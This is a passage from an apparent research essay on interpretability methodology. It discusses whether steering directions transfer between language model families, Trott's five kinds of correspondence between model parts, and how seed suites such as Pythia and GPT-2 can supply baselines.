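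The appropriate baseline for this narrower claim comes from repeating the fine-tuning. Instruction-tuning Qwen2.5-7B twice with different seeds and swapping vectors between the two copies would show whether 0.36 is low for related models or about as high as they get.

Some of the transferred gain may also come from changing the first word of the answer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector trained only at the last layer mostly made answers begin with "To". Adding that word to the prompt without steering gave about 75% of that vector's gain. The transferred vectors covered all layers and probably did more than this, but adding "To" without steering in each receiving model would be a simple control.

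You can't tell from family names whether two models have a common ancestor. Huang and colleagues moved vectors between Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 without a map, which was possible because the two models have the same width. All but one of the 14 scores were within about six percentage points of 50%, roughly chance. This suggests that the models have unrelated coordinates despite their shared name. Moving a vector without a map is therefore a useful first test. If it works, the models probably share coordinates, and successful transfer between them is weak evidence about independently trained models.

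### Trott's five kinds of correspondence

Much of the disagreement over whether a finding "generalises" comes from different ideas of what should match. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways in which parts of two models may correspond:

- Functional: they do the same job.
- Developmental: they appear at similar points in training.
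- Positional: they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- Relational: they interact with other parts of the model in the same way.
- Configurational: they occupy corresponding regions of weight space or activation space.

Trott treats a functional match as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and other kinds of match as additional evidence. For directions, refitting in every model tests for a functional match. Mapping a direction from one model to another also tests for a configurational match. A direction could pass the first test in every family and fail the second, so a paper should state which kind of correspondence it claims.

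Trott's own experiment is one of the few that compare variation between seeds with variation between sizes. It uses nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14M to 410M parameters. At 16 points in each training run, Trott measured how strongly each attention head attended to the previous token and recorded the highest value. The resulting curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. In larger models, this attention appeared slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The layer where it appeared varied much more than the curves did, even among seeds of the same size.

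The seeds support the claim that size makes a small difference to timing. The exact p-values are less reliable, because 36 runs give 630 pairs and the analysis of correlations treats these pairs as independent. The claim that all the models develop alike also needs a baseline, because any two curves that stay low for the first thousand steps and then rise will correlate strongly, even if they measure unrelated things. Comparing previous-token attention in one run with another kind of attention in another run would show how much of the 0.95 correlation is specific to previous-token attention. Trott also measured only where heads attend, not how they affect the output.

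Trott considers the objection that generalisation is too hard to study because seeds and intermediate checkpoints don't exist for most models, and replies that this difficulty doesn't make the question less important. Trott adds that the problem is even worse, because companies and researchers build models for their own purposes, so the available ones aren't a representative sample. But researchers can still use suites such as Pythia and OLMo 2, and not every study needs every resource. For example, a study of which layer an attention head is in doesn't need intermediate checkpoints.

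This is a good reason to collect seed baselines, but it doesn't help someone who wants to make a claim about Llama today. Without other seeds of Llama, the evidence supports a claim about particular checkpoints, such as "this direction transfers from Qwen2-7B to Llama-2-7B". Extending that claim to the model families requires an assumption about how much new training runs would vary.

### What existing seed suites can support

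Public suites allow at least one proper comparison between families. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) lists two suites besides the PolyPythias: five GPT-2 seeds at each size, and six seeds of Parc-Pythia, a 160M model. The Parc-Pythia runs stop after about 2 billion tokens, and one GPT-2 medium run has a known fault, so fewer of these runs are usable.

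GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both have activations with 768 entries, so a researcher could transfer directions between all 15 runs (five of GPT-2 and ten of Pythia) and compare transfer within GPT-2, within Pythia and between the two. Each run could also be scored separately, for example by the effect of its refitted direction. If the families didn't differ, the probability that all five GPT-2 scores would fall above or below all ten Pythia scores would be at most 2/3,003. With one outside model and ten seeds, the bound is 2/11, or about 0.18.

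Even a clear difference between families wouldn't identify its cause, because GPT-2 and Pythia differ in training text, tokenizer and architecture. Attributing the difference to the tokenizer would require training models that differ only in the tokenizer, with several seeds of each. Comparisons between sizes have a similar problem, because the main Pythia models saw the same text in the same order, whereas different seeds did not. Agreement between seeds is therefore a practical ceiling for these comparisons, but two sizes could exceed it.

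The comparison should also adjust for width. A linear map from Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions can reach at most 512 of Pythia-160M's 768, while a map between two seeds of Pythia-160M can reach all of them. This limit could cause part of any loss in mapping between the two sizes. Restricting the map between seeds to 512 dimensions would make the comparison fairer.

The largest gap is that the models with public seeds are much smaller than the models people want to understand. A 7-billion-parameter model, for example, is about 17 times the size of Pythia-410M. Larger models seem to resemble one another more. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, similarity between families rose with size up to about 1 billion parameters and then levelled off. In Trott's data, curves from models of different sizes were also more alike when the models were larger.

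If seeds follow the same trend, a baseline from 410M models would underestimate how well directions transfer between seeds at 7B. A transfer of 0.45 between families might then match the baseline even though 7B seeds would reach 0.8. The baseline would also overestimate the gap between seeds, which could hide a real difference between families. Researchers can check for such a trend by measuring the baseline at all five PolyPythias sizes. If it is still changing between 160M and 410M, they have little basis for applying it to a model of 7B or more.
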